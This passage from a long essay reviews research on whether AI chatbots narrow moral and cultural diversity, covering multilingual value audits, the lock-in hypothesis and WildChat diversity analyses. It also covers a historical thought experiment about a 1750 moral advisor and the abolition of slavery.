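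| Personal and bioethical morality | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to WEIRD averages | Shrink markedly |
| Public order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than non-WEIRD publics, mixed elsewhere | No clear change |
| Political violence | Political violence | Generally more accepting | Grow |

Most of the convergence between WEIRD and other countries comes from questions about personal and bioethical morality. The model also condemned fare dodging and tax cheating in nearly every language, but this added little to the convergence because people in several non-WEIRD countries already condemn them.

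Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of the gap in personal morality. They write in their results that the model was more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD group, because the gaps there were mostly negative. But their appendix calculates each gap as the survey average minus the model's answer, so a negative gap means that the model was more accepting. Their description of the scatterplots supports this reading, since the model's answers cluster around the range found in WEIRD countries, where people accept these acts more than people elsewhere do. Describing the model as more restrictive was almost certainly a mistake.

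The paper also calls the gaps on civic norms negative, although by its formula a stricter model should produce positive ones. The model's answers on civic norms lie near the bottom of the scale, so the direction is still clear. The public order result is less certain, because the results section describes a consistent shift for non-WEIRD countries but the discussion reports no strong or systematic distortion along cultural lines.

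The survey asks only one question about political violence, and its wording could mean anything from a scuffle at a protest to an assassination. People in every country rated it low. The model's answers varied much more, possibly because the phrase suggests different things in different languages. If two countries were 0.5 points apart in the surveys and 2 points apart in the model's answers, a pull of 0.2 toward the model would widen the gap between their users to 0.8 points, even as those users grew closer on divorce.

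### Other models and other wordings

One small model from 2024 is a narrow basis for conclusions about the advice people get now. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten value-survey questions to 12 models, including gpt-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges countries along two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, such as physical and economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation.

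Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten were all on the self-expression side, which fits earlier findings of a Western lean. Vicario and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, which was the most extreme of the ten. It scored 6.05 on the self-expression axis, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o and 1.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other models may therefore compress moral differences less.

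These positions are imprecise. Rewriting the instructions in a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Nguyen and Ahmad also added the random variation between runs to the variation from wording, then divided the sum by the spread between the models' average answers. The result exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question combinations (42%), which they take as a sign that the survey cannot reliably locate a model. But the ratio also rises when models give similar answers, because the spread is then small, so some of the 42% may reflect that similarity as well as a poor survey.

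The sensitivity to wording is also a problem for the multilingual audit. Vicario and colleagues ran each question ten times, which averages out random variation, but they used only one wording in each language. Some of the differences they found between languages may come from how a translator phrased a question.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models vary a great deal in how much they compress differences between countries. He asked several models to answer a questionnaire on moral foundations as people from 19 countries. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between countries on only 2 of the 36 questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B's on 34. Larger versions of a model did not consistently match people's answers better.

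### Advice to users in ten countries

Models might lean differently when someone asks for help with a real problem. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas written as if by users in ten countries. In one, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad while their aging parents struggle at home. Two other models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the group first) to 5 (strongly individualist). The table gives average scores for some of the countries.

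| User's country | Own language, country not stated | Own language, country stated |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.23 | Not tested |
| Nigeria (in English) | 4.17 | 3.77 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 |

The advice was much less individualist for a user writing in Hindi than for an American, and stating the country often moved it further toward the group. Except for India, every average in the table is still above the midpoint of 3. Claude and GPT-5.4 leaned toward individualism by almost the same amount, and Gemini somewhat less.

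Jeripity Venkata found that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was largest in Nigeria (1.85), while in Japan the advice was less individualist than local values. The survey scores behind these figures are doubtful. On attitudes to authority, China scores exactly 1.00 and Mexico exactly 5.00. Jeripity Venkata explains such values as national averages at the end of the survey's response scale, but that would require every respondent in the country to have given the same extreme answer. The rescaling of the scores has probably exaggerated the differences between countries. This may explain the reversed gap in Japan, which scores 5.00 on both religion and divorce.

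The scores for the advice do not depend on that rescaling, but the two scoring models' ratings correlated only moderately (0.575), and nobody from the ten countries rated the answers. The study also did not collect advice from local people on the same dilemmas, so it is unclear how individualist a Nigerian friend's advice would have been.

Telling a chatbot where one lives helps only if the model can accurately predict what people there value. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study in which Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked several models to predict how an average person in each of 48 countries would answer questionnaires. They compared the predictions with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Canada, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.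 The pattern persisted when the researchers used local languages. The participants answered online, so they may be more educated and globally connected than their compatriots, but that would probably make them easier for the models to predict.

### Indian and American writers

The best evidence that users adopt a model's Western leanings comes from a writing experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). The experiment included 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had always lived in the country where they were born. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest wrote without suggestions.

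Everyone wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Although the researchers did not tell the model to favor American examples, its first suggestion for Indian writers was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the Indian and American texts were, and trained a classifier to tell which country a writer came from.

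| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier's accuracy, all four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier's accuracy, leave requests only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The classifier's accuracy fell most for the leave requests, which mention no dishes or festivals. The suggestions therefore seem to have affected how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Texts also became more alike within each country.

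Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had AI with writers from the other country who did not, to see which group had moved toward the other. With AI, Indians' writing was 0.22 standard deviations more similar to that of unaided Americans, and Americans' writing was 0.12 standard deviations more similar to that of unaided Indians. The researchers conclude that AI mainly shifted writing toward American styles, but they did not test the difference between these two figures. Their significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although 118 people wrote all the texts, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

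Indians also took more of their text from the AI than Americans did (53% compared with 42%), which could account for some of the asymmetry. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this heavier reliance is part of the effect, because people outside the West tend to trust AI more and suggestions are more useful to people writing in a second language.

The Indian writers who had AI mostly kept their own subjects. Three of the 36 chose sushi as their favorite food, compared with none of the 24 without AI. Of those with AI, 44% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 54% of those without. These groups are too small to show a real change in preferences.

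The experiment measured participants' writing, not their moral beliefs. Participants filled in a short version of Schwartz's value questionnaire after writing, and Indians and Americans differed on eight of the ten values. But the researchers used the answers only to confirm that the two groups were culturally different. Comparing the answers of Indians who had AI suggestions with those of Indians who did not could have given a first indication of whether the suggestions also changed their values, although a sample of 60 would reveal only a large effect.

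The experiments in Hong Kong and Japan described earlier changed moral judgments outside the West, but they used chatbots that argued for a position, not ordinary assistants.

### When the verdict survives and the reason does not

A tradition can lose its distinctive concepts even if its members keep making the same judgments. Ubuntu, an ethic with roots in sub-Saharan Africa, has concepts that could be lost this way. It understands personhood in terms of relationships with other people. According to *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ubuntu holds that right actions are those that connect people, and that human beings have special worth because of their capacity for harmonious relationships. Kantian ethics, by contrast, bases that worth on the capacity for self-governance.

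The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has discussed a choice between saving your mother and saving a stranger. According to a summary of his talk in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Ubuntu and Western theories both support saving your mother, but for different reasons. Under Ubuntu, the reason is the long-standing communal tie between you. If a chatbot told people to save their mothers because everyone has a right to put their own family first, it would reach the same verdict but replace the value of the relationship with a personal entitlement. Someone who had learned only the chatbot's reason might think differently about cases where they would rather not exercise that right, such as caring for an estranged parent.

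Vicario and colleagues asked only for verdicts, so their questions would miss this loss. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked at reasons as well as verdicts. They gave moral questions in six languages to 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The verdicts differed considerably between languages. On questions that native speakers had also judged, the models' score for matching the speakers' verdicts was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is a perfect score.

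The reasons differed much less. Another model classified Qwen-3.5-27B's explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarianism was the most common theory in five of the six languages, with 38% to 56% of the classifications, while duty-based reasoning led in Hindi. Appeals to divine command never exceeded 3%, even in Arabic. The Chinese explanations did not clearly emphasize harmony, though Farid and colleagues had expected them to, based on research on Chinese moral thought. An expert checked the classifications of only 40 explanations, all in English or Hindi. It is also hard to say how much appeal to divine command or harmony is missing without comparable explanations from Arabic and Chinese speakers.

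Confucian ethics offers a more everyday example than the rescue case. In that tradition, a child's duty to care for aging parents comes with being their child, and an eldest child may have particular obligations. The eldest child in Jeripity Venkata's dilemma reports this view from relatives and the community. A chatbot could advise staying but still describe the duty as one of several "expectations" to weigh against personal goals, which would turn an obligation that comes with a role into a preference that other people hold. One of the scoring models rated the advice across all ten dilemmas at about 4.6 out of 5 for autonomy, but only 2.77 for orientation toward family.

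Religious content can disappear in a similar way. Agarwal and colleagues compare two accounts of the Hindu festival of Diwali. The writer without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, while the writer with AI described lights, sweets, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". The second account illustrates how a generic description can leave out worship without being false. Different people wrote the two accounts, and the researchers picked them as illustrations, so the comparison does not show that AI removed the worship from anyone's account.

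A word can remain common after most people have stopped using it for the original idea. A footnote in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) points out that a web search for "ubuntu" brings up a computer operating system of that name.

### Minority traditions inside a country

Vicario and colleagues represent India by Hindi alone, and Bolivia, Guatemala and Peru by Spanish alone. Their audit contains no answers in Tamil, Quechua, Aymara or any Mayan language, so it cannot show how the model treats the moral traditions of the people who speak them. They chose these languages to match the survey questionnaires, so the human data have a similar gap. For countries represented by several languages, such as Nigeria, they combine the answers into one national average.

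Averages can almost completely hide the loss of a minority tradition. Suppose 10% of a country's people rate an act 9 out of 10, and everyone else rates it 3. The national average is 3.6. If the minority came to agree with the majority, the average would fall only to 3.0, but the standard deviation within the country would fall from 1.8 to zero. A comparison of national averages would show only a slight change of opinion.

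The same problem affects attempts to correct the Western lean. A national model is one possible remedy, but if its developers aimed at the national average, it could give a religious or linguistic minority the majority's answers. Agarwal and colleagues warn that treating "India" or "Africa" as one culture may itself contribute to cultural erasure.

### Change through contact, and the wish for an outside view

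Moral traditions have always changed through migration, trade, schooling and conquest, and many people abandon parts of their own for good reasons. Survey trends among chatbot users would therefore show little about the chatbots' effect without a comparison group. An advisor that tried to preserve traditions could also do harm by telling people that their society is more traditional than it is. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models do this to Japanese users. The scaling problem makes that result weak, but Zewail and colleagues' study gives independent evidence that models misjudge other countries' values.

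Some people ask a chatbot because it does not share their community's outlook. In another of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a woman married for six months wants to keep her career, but her husband and both families expect her to give it up. In a third, relatives are pressing someone with severe anxiety not to see a therapist. Advice that matched the local average might only repeat what these people hear at home. The audit would count such advice as well aligned and an answer that supported the woman's career as a Western bias.

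The chatbot may be this woman's only source of advice that differs from her family's, so it gives her more views to consider. But if women in every country get the same answer for the same reasons, views can become more varied within each household and less varied across the world. The worldwide loss would depend partly on whether the chatbot also explains the family's reasons in terms the family would recognize, because she could then reject their conclusion and still understand the tradition behind it.

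## The lock-in model and its test on chat records

In the experiments on advice, people moved toward a chatbot whose position stayed fixed. In everyday use, the chatbot's position can also change, because developers train new models on what people write, and some of those people have already taken a chatbot's advice. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He, Tejasveer Chugh and Max Kleiman-Weiner argue that this loop can lock a whole population into a false belief. They support the argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real chat records.

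The loop misleads people because each side treats the other's view as independent evidence. Suppose you suspect that a neighbor cheats on her taxes and mention it to a friend. A month later the friend, who has forgotten that the story came from you, tells you that the neighbor is a tax cheat. You feel surer, although the only evidence is still your own suspicion. A chatbot that learns from its users could mislead millions of people in the same way.

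### The model step by step

The model has N agents, of which one is an AI and the other N − 1 are people. They are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each round goes as follows:

1. Everyone makes a new private observation of the number, which is right on average but contains random error.
2. Each person tells the AI their current belief and how confident they are in it.
3. The AI combines these beliefs, counting each person's confidence at a fraction λ₁ of its stated value, and announces the result.
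4. Each person combines the announcement, counted at a fraction λ₂ of its stated confidence, with all their own observations so far.

Confidence here works like a count of observations, and more confident beliefs get more weight. A trust of 1 means treating someone else's belief as just as reliable as one's own, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. The people in the model do not talk to each other.

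Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on one product:

g = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

Everyone's belief approaches the true number if g is at most 1 and settles on a false one if g is greater than 1. The result still holds if the trusts differ between people and change slowly, as long as the loop stays strong enough. The theorem as printed refers to the average of a person's own observations, which always approaches the truth. The proof concerns the combined belief from step 4, so this looks like a slip in notation.

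Suppose N = 101, so there are 100 people, and each has one observation's worth of evidence. If both trusts are 0.1, the AI counts 100 × 0.1 = 10 observations, and each person then adds 0.1 × 10 = 1. Each person gets back as much evidence as they started with, so g is exactly 1. Beliefs still approach the truth, but people become far too confident because they keep counting the same evidence.

If both trusts are 0.2, the AI counts 20 observations and each person adds 4. Those 4 become 16 on the next trip around the loop, and then 64. New observations arrive at a steady rate, so they can never catch up with the repeated early ones. This double counting drives the theorem, and it happens because each person assumes that the AI's announcement doesn't depend on what they told it earlier.

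"False" here means only "not exactly right." By the paper's equations, with both trusts at 0.2, the final belief would typically miss the true number by less than a tenth of the typical error in a single observation. The error is small because the early rounds already pool evidence from 100 people. The more serious result is that later evidence stops mattering.

Lock-in would be worse if the early evidence were biased. Random errors partly cancel out when people pool their observations, but a prejudice that most people share does not. If such a prejudice dominated the first rounds, the loop would preserve it even if people's later experience contradicted it. A model can also preserve old values without any loop if it learns the norms of one period and developers keep using it after society's norms have changed. This would happen with an advisor trained only on the writing of an earlier century.

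### Does the threshold apply to a real chatbot?

Because g rises with the number of people, two trust values of 0.00004 would be enough to meet the condition with 900 million users. In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that popular products meet it easily, because people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows. They point out that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private conversation with five friends.

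The AI's trust in each person could also fall as the number of users grows. If the AI divides a fixed amount of trust equally among its users, adding users does not change g. If that total is 1, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than their own judgment. Some people may do so on some questions, but the theorem cannot show how common this is. Applying the theorem to a real chatbot would require estimates of both kinds of trust, which the paper does not give.

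The researchers also argue that lock-in can occur with any number of agents, so personalizing a chatbot would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. This is mathematically true, but with one person and one AI, g is λ₁ × λ₂, so lock-in would require at least one side to trust the other more than itself. Such private lock-in would also preserve the differences between people.

Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking and the abilities models acquire without learning from people work against the loop, but they leave open how strong this effect would be.

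### If there is no moral fact to find

The model assumes that everyone's observations point toward the same fact. That is reasonable for a question like the height of a mountain, but people who think there are no moral facts will reject it for a question like whether euthanasia is wrong, and will see no sense in calling the final belief false. Qiu and colleagues write that, where there is no objective truth, a population may instead converge on harmful beliefs, such as support for slavery, but their theorem does not cover that case.

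But the equations can be adapted to it. Suppose each person's experience keeps supporting their own position instead of a shared truth, and the AI has no observations of its own. When g is below 1, the gap between any two people eventually shrinks to 1 − g times what it would be without the AI. The table again uses 100 people, and its last column comes from this extension, not from the paper.

| Both trusts | g | Belief if there is a shared fact | Gap left between people with different positions |
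|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | Approaches the truth | 75% |
| 0.07 | 0.49 | Approaches the truth | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1 | Approaches the truth, with too much confidence | None |
| 0.2 | 4 | Settles on a false value | None |

The threshold therefore matters less for moral homogenization than for finding the truth. Trusts of 0.07 would leave people's factual beliefs sound but remove about half of their moral differences. In this version, g plays the same part as the pull, w, in the earlier arithmetic, except that it depends on the whole loop, not only on how far each person moves after one piece of advice.

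### A hundred simulated people and one authority

The researchers also simulated the loop by having GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 people and an authority that those people consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One was whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis.

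In each round, a simulated person stated a belief in fewer than ten words. The authority saw this belief and others from the group, and picked the one that best represented its own view. The person was told that the authority had expertise and that they had, for example, "moderately high trust" in it, and then updated their belief. Another model scored every belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

On the Ginsburg question, beliefs started in two camps, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9, on the side of defending her decision. Beliefs on the other three topics also gathered near 0.1 or 0.9, and the researchers report similar results across eight runs.

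The published transcripts contain a clear case of double counting. One simulated person believed that Ginsburg had been selfish not to retire, and the authority repeated that belief word for word. The person took this as confirmation and moved to a stronger claim, that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

The instructions to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex probably account for some of the result, because they push the simulated people's beliefs toward the ends of the scale. The same model also played everyone, so its opinion of Ginsburg could have drawn them all in one direction. Runs with an authority that could not see the group's beliefs would help separate the effect of the loop from that of the model's opinion.

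An earlier version of the simulation gives more reason for caution. In it, 100 simulated users asked a tutor questions and edited a shared list of 100 statements, which the tutor also read. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list. The topic was research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. But when the researchers stopped cutting the list to 100 items, the effect disappeared. They concluded that the limit had caused most of the effect, dropped this design and reported the failure in an appendix.

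Simulations with an AI that does not learn from people have had more mixed results. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, again with models playing the people. It compared each group's final average rating, on a five-point scale, with that of comparable groups that had no AI. A neutral AI changed the average by 0.069 points in mixed groups and by 0.123 points in groups of similar people. An AI that knew a person's profile and argued against them changed it by 0.211 points in mixed groups.

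Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people talk each other into more extreme views and that a neutral AI moderates those views. If so, the AI would expose people in these groups to another view, but it could also bring opposing groups closer. The effects are small, and the researchers counted a difference in averages in either direction as influence. This measure would include some random variation, and it can't show whether people's views became less spread out.

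### What the chat records measure

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year through a free website. They removed 97,809 conversations that appeared to come from automated use of the site.

They then had language models list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "government research". They sorted about 5.4 million concepts into a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and larger clusters of related concepts further up. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

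To measure diversity, the researchers imagined drawing two concepts at random from users' messages and finding the smallest cluster that contains both. Their score is

diversity = 1 − log(average of [size of tree ÷ size of that cluster]) ÷ log(size of tree).

The score is 1 if the two concepts are usually so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, and 0 if everyone mentions the same concept. A score of 0.5 would mean that users' concepts all fell within a cluster of about 2,300 of the 5.4 million concepts.

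This measure is better than a count of topics because it treats "income tax" and "wealth tax" as close together. But like the measures of wording discussed earlier, it does not record what people believe. Requests for help defending euthanasia would contribute nearly the same concepts as requests for help opposing it. The score could also fall because more people asked about one election, even if they disagreed about it as much as before.

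### The falls after new releases

The researchers first asked whether diversity fell over the year. For concepts related to values, it fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model. Across all concepts, it fell for both models. People may have moved different kinds of work to different models, but the researchers doubt that this explains the difference between the models in value-related concepts.

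They then tested whether diversity turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model. They fitted one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, and compared the slopes at that date. This method detects a bend in the trend, whereas the abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops". Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt bend suggests that the new version caused it.

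Diversity of value-related concepts turned downward at all three switches with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo, and all three bends were statistically significant. Other measures of diversity gave broadly similar results, except that the variety of topics appeared to turn upward after the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, a marginally significant result (p = 0.06).

The most useful evidence on the size of the effect is a separate analysis of the site's heaviest users, 181 of them in the main version. It compared each person's messages before and after updates, adjusting for date, language, conversation length and other factors. Diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The result on the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

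The published coefficients are hard to interpret because the researchers left the main measure unscaled in this analysis, so the coefficients are not on the diversity score's 0-to-1 scale. In standard deviations of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, diversity fell by about 0.11 per update on three measures, including the main one, and by 0.04 or less on the other three. These changes are small, though they could add up if every update had the same effect.

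As people used the chatbots more, diversity tended to fall among heavy users but rose among light users. New users may discover more things to do with a chatbot over time, and those who find its answers unhelpful may leave, so those who remain may not be typical.

### Other explanations for the falls

A new version can change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. If it is better at writing essays, students may ask it for more essays on the same few school topics. Following the same people before and after an update accounts for changes in who uses the site, but not fully for changes in the tasks they bring. The version switches also happened during a year of rapid change in AI use. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such influences may remain and call their evidence early-stage.

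Even if an update did narrow what people wrote, that would establish only half of the loop, the chatbot's effect on its users. The new version might have given more uniform answers, which made people's follow-up questions more uniform, even if it had learned nothing from recent users. Testing whether users also shape the chatbot would require comparing updates trained on recent conversations with similar updates trained without them, which only developers can easily do. The researchers suggest that outsiders could instead run randomized experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

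WildChat therefore gives a reason to study the loop but little evidence about moral convergence, because its records don't include people's verdicts or the weight they give each value.

### Slower moral change without uniformity

Newer models of the loop show that AI could slow moral change even if people stay different from each other. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant learns its user's values from past behavior and pulls the user back toward them. Meanwhile, changing circumstances alter which values would suit people best.

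When circumstances change at a steady rate, a user's values trail behind by

(α + λ) ÷ (λ × w) steps,

where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and w is how fast people learn from their circumstances. With the researchers' default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps. Without an assistant, it is 20. Raising α to 0.5 makes it 120.

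This lock-in differs from the one Qiu and colleagues describe, because each assistant ties its user to that user's own past. Two people who disagree can keep disagreeing, but both change their minds more slowly. If institutions respond to what people value, they also change more slowly, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation.

Uniformity returns when the developer gives all the assistants some of its own values. Suppose two groups live in circumstances that favor opposite values, +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If each assistant weights the developer's values and its user's equally, with the same default settings, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves their difference even if they never meet.

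The model measures success by how well values fit present circumstances, which is a doubtful standard for moral progress. An early abolitionist in a society that depended on slavery would have scored badly. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting society can be a moral necessity.

### Whose views the loop repeats

Faster learning would reduce the assistant's lag in that model, but it could make a shared AI worse. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one AI that learns from everyone's beliefs and reports a summary back. People also listen to each other, mostly within their own group. If the AI updates quickly, it repeats beliefs that the larger group has already reinforced among its own members. When the AI updates slowly, some training weights reliably improve on having no AI across different degrees of segregation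 and reliance on AI, but when it updates quickly, no range of weights does.

If the majority is three times the size of the minority and both rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 90% of the training weight always makes the final belief less accurate. Using a separate AI for each topic, trained on the group that knows that topic best, makes beliefs about every topic more accurate than they would be without AI. Replacing these AIs with a single global one makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

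People in this model all end up agreeing even without an AI, so it can't show whether AI reduces disagreement, only whose early views shape the agreement. Like the lock-in model, it assumes that there is a right answer, so a moral sceptic could accept only its account of influence. Even so, a loop that favors the majority's beliefs would be a concern for minority moral traditions, which already have less text for models to learn from. Retraining may add to the problem, since models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rarest kinds of human content, according to *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026).

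### When people stop working things out

People might also contribute less to the stock of moral ideas that everyone draws on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this for knowledge in general. When people work out a problem, they get an answer and also produce something others can learn from. An AI gives them the answer without producing anything others can learn from. If its advice is accurate enough and people put in much less effort as a result, general knowledge can eventually vanish, even though each person still gets good advice.

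This outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, says summaries often omit this condition. People may also keep arguing about morality for reasons that have little to do with finding an answer, such as loyalty, anger or enjoyment. Two housemates who ask a chatbot to settle a quarrel may skip the conversation in which one of them would have found a better reason, or they may argue anyway.

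A loss of variety could also slow the discovery of new ideas. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that reliance on AI narrows the range of what people produce and so slows the process by which each generation builds on the last.

People can counter these effects by checking what they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarizes a model by Collins and colleagues in which an AI follows the population's average belief. Being able to copy from the AI does not by itself make the population better off in the long run. The population does benefit if people can override the AI and learn for themselves when a copied answer fails. Failure is harder to notice with moral advice than with a recipe, since someone who follows bad advice about an estranged parent may never learn that it was bad.

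## What an advisor from an earlier century would have taught

A whole society can follow bad moral advice without realizing it is bad. In 1750 Parliament passed an act to extend and improve British trade with Africa. Its preamble called the trade very advantageous to Great Britain and necessary for supplying the colonies with enough enslaved people at reasonable prices. That summer John Newton, who later became a clergyman and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", took command of a slave ship for the first time. He was deeply religious but had no scruples about the work, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of a lecture by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Newton later recalled that people considered it a genteel occupation.

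### What respectable people believed

The institutions a Briton might have turned to for moral guidance took slavery for granted. The Church of England's missionary society owned a sugar plantation in Barbados worked by enslaved people. In 1729 the government's two senior law officers advised that neither baptism nor arrival in England made an enslaved person free.

Opposition to slavery was scattered. The French philosopher Montesquieu had ridiculed the usual defenses of slavery in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), and Francis Hutcheson had taught against hereditary slavery at Glasgow. Some Quakers, members of a small Protestant denomination, thought that no Christian should own another person. Horace Walpole, a member of Parliament, called the slave trade horrid in a letter to a friend in 1750. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled, but British readers rarely saw their views in print.

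### How opinion changed

The Quakers acted first, resolving in 1761 to expel members who traded in slaves. In 1772 the judge Lord Mansfield ruled that James Somerset's owner could not force him out of England to be sold in Jamaica. In 1787 a committee of twelve men, nine of them Quakers, began a national campaign against the slave trade. Within a few years, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), Britain was full of pamphlets, poems, sermons and images about the horrors of the trade. Local groups across the country petitioned Parliament, and people of different classes and churches stopped buying sugar grown by enslaved workers.

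Enslaved and formerly enslaved people did much to change opinion. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published a widely read account of his life in 1789. Newton published an account of the trade in 1788, more than thirty years after his last voyage, and looked back on his part in it with horror.

The campaign then stalled. In 1792 the House of Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords did not agree, and a conservative reaction to the French Revolution made any reform look dangerous. HistPhil attributes the campaign's recovery to persistent activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people in the colonies. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire.

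The historian Christopher Leslie Brown has studied why the British campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s and not earlier. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an Asterisk interview about his book *Moral Capital*, he argues that the American Revolution and its aftermath created new political and moral values that made such a campaign possible. During the war, each side had accused the other of hypocrisy for talking about liberty while profiting from slavery.

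Brown doubts that abolition was inevitable. People in many earlier societies questioned slavery, but none built a lasting and successful moral campaign against it, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization that interviewed him. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent campaigns. This inference from an absence does not show how likely a second campaign would have been if the British one had failed. But if Brown is right, anything that weakened the early dissenters might have mattered a great deal.

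### Asking an advisor in 1750

Suppose John Newton could have consulted an advisor trained on everything printed in English by 1750, whose makers had adjusted its answers to suit the educated readers who rated them. If he had asked whether a Christian may command a slave ship, it would most likely have answered that the trade was lawful and useful to the nation, and that a captain should treat his crew and captives humanely. This advice might have made Newton a slightly kinder captain, but it would not have told him to refuse the command.

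The same advisor could probably have explained Montesquieu's objections if Newton had asked for them. But a man without scruples has no reason to ask, so the advisor's moral default would have mattered more than the range of views it could describe.

The national advisor would have given a Quaker with doubts about slavery the same answer it would have given Newton. The Quakers came to oppose slavery over decades in their own meetings, where members who opposed it kept raising the subject. If they had taken their doubts to the advisor instead, some might have decided that slavery was a regrettable necessity.

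Such a loss could be too small for a survey to detect. If one Briton in 10,000 was ready to campaign against the slave trade in 1787, there were roughly 900 such people. An advisor that talked half of them out of it would have changed the minds of 0.005% of the population, and neither the average opinion nor its standard deviation would have moved noticeably. Researchers who look for moral homogenization in the spread of opinion would miss the loss.

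The example has limits. The advisor might have spread dissent faster than pamphlets could, by telling anyone who asked what went on aboard the ships. Its makers might also have rated its answers by a standard other than respectable opinion.

### Models trained on each century's text

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build something like this advisor in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and made two language models for each of nine centuries. Tianyi Qiu, who led the work, also helped develop the lock-in model.

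For each model, they started from Llama 3, a family of Meta models already trained on modern text, and trained a version of it further on one century's books, legal documents and other writings. They then taught the model to follow instructions, using about 3,000 questions and answers chosen to express no moral preferences and refer to no particular period. Before this training, another modern model had cleaned the historical texts and translated older English into modern English.

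The researchers published two of the models' answers to a question about the relation between God and the King. In the thirteenth-century model's answer, God has authority over all creation, and the King must uphold God's laws and is accountable to God for his actions. In the twenty-first-century model's answer, the relation depends on culture and religion.

The difference is in the right direction, but the older model also wrote that "in many monarchies" people often consider the King to be appointed by God. A modern encyclopedia would describe the belief that way, while someone who held it would more likely have said that God appointed the King. Llama 3 was trained on millions of modern pages before any medieval ones, so the older model probably contains knowledge about the thirteenth century without fully reflecting its outlook.

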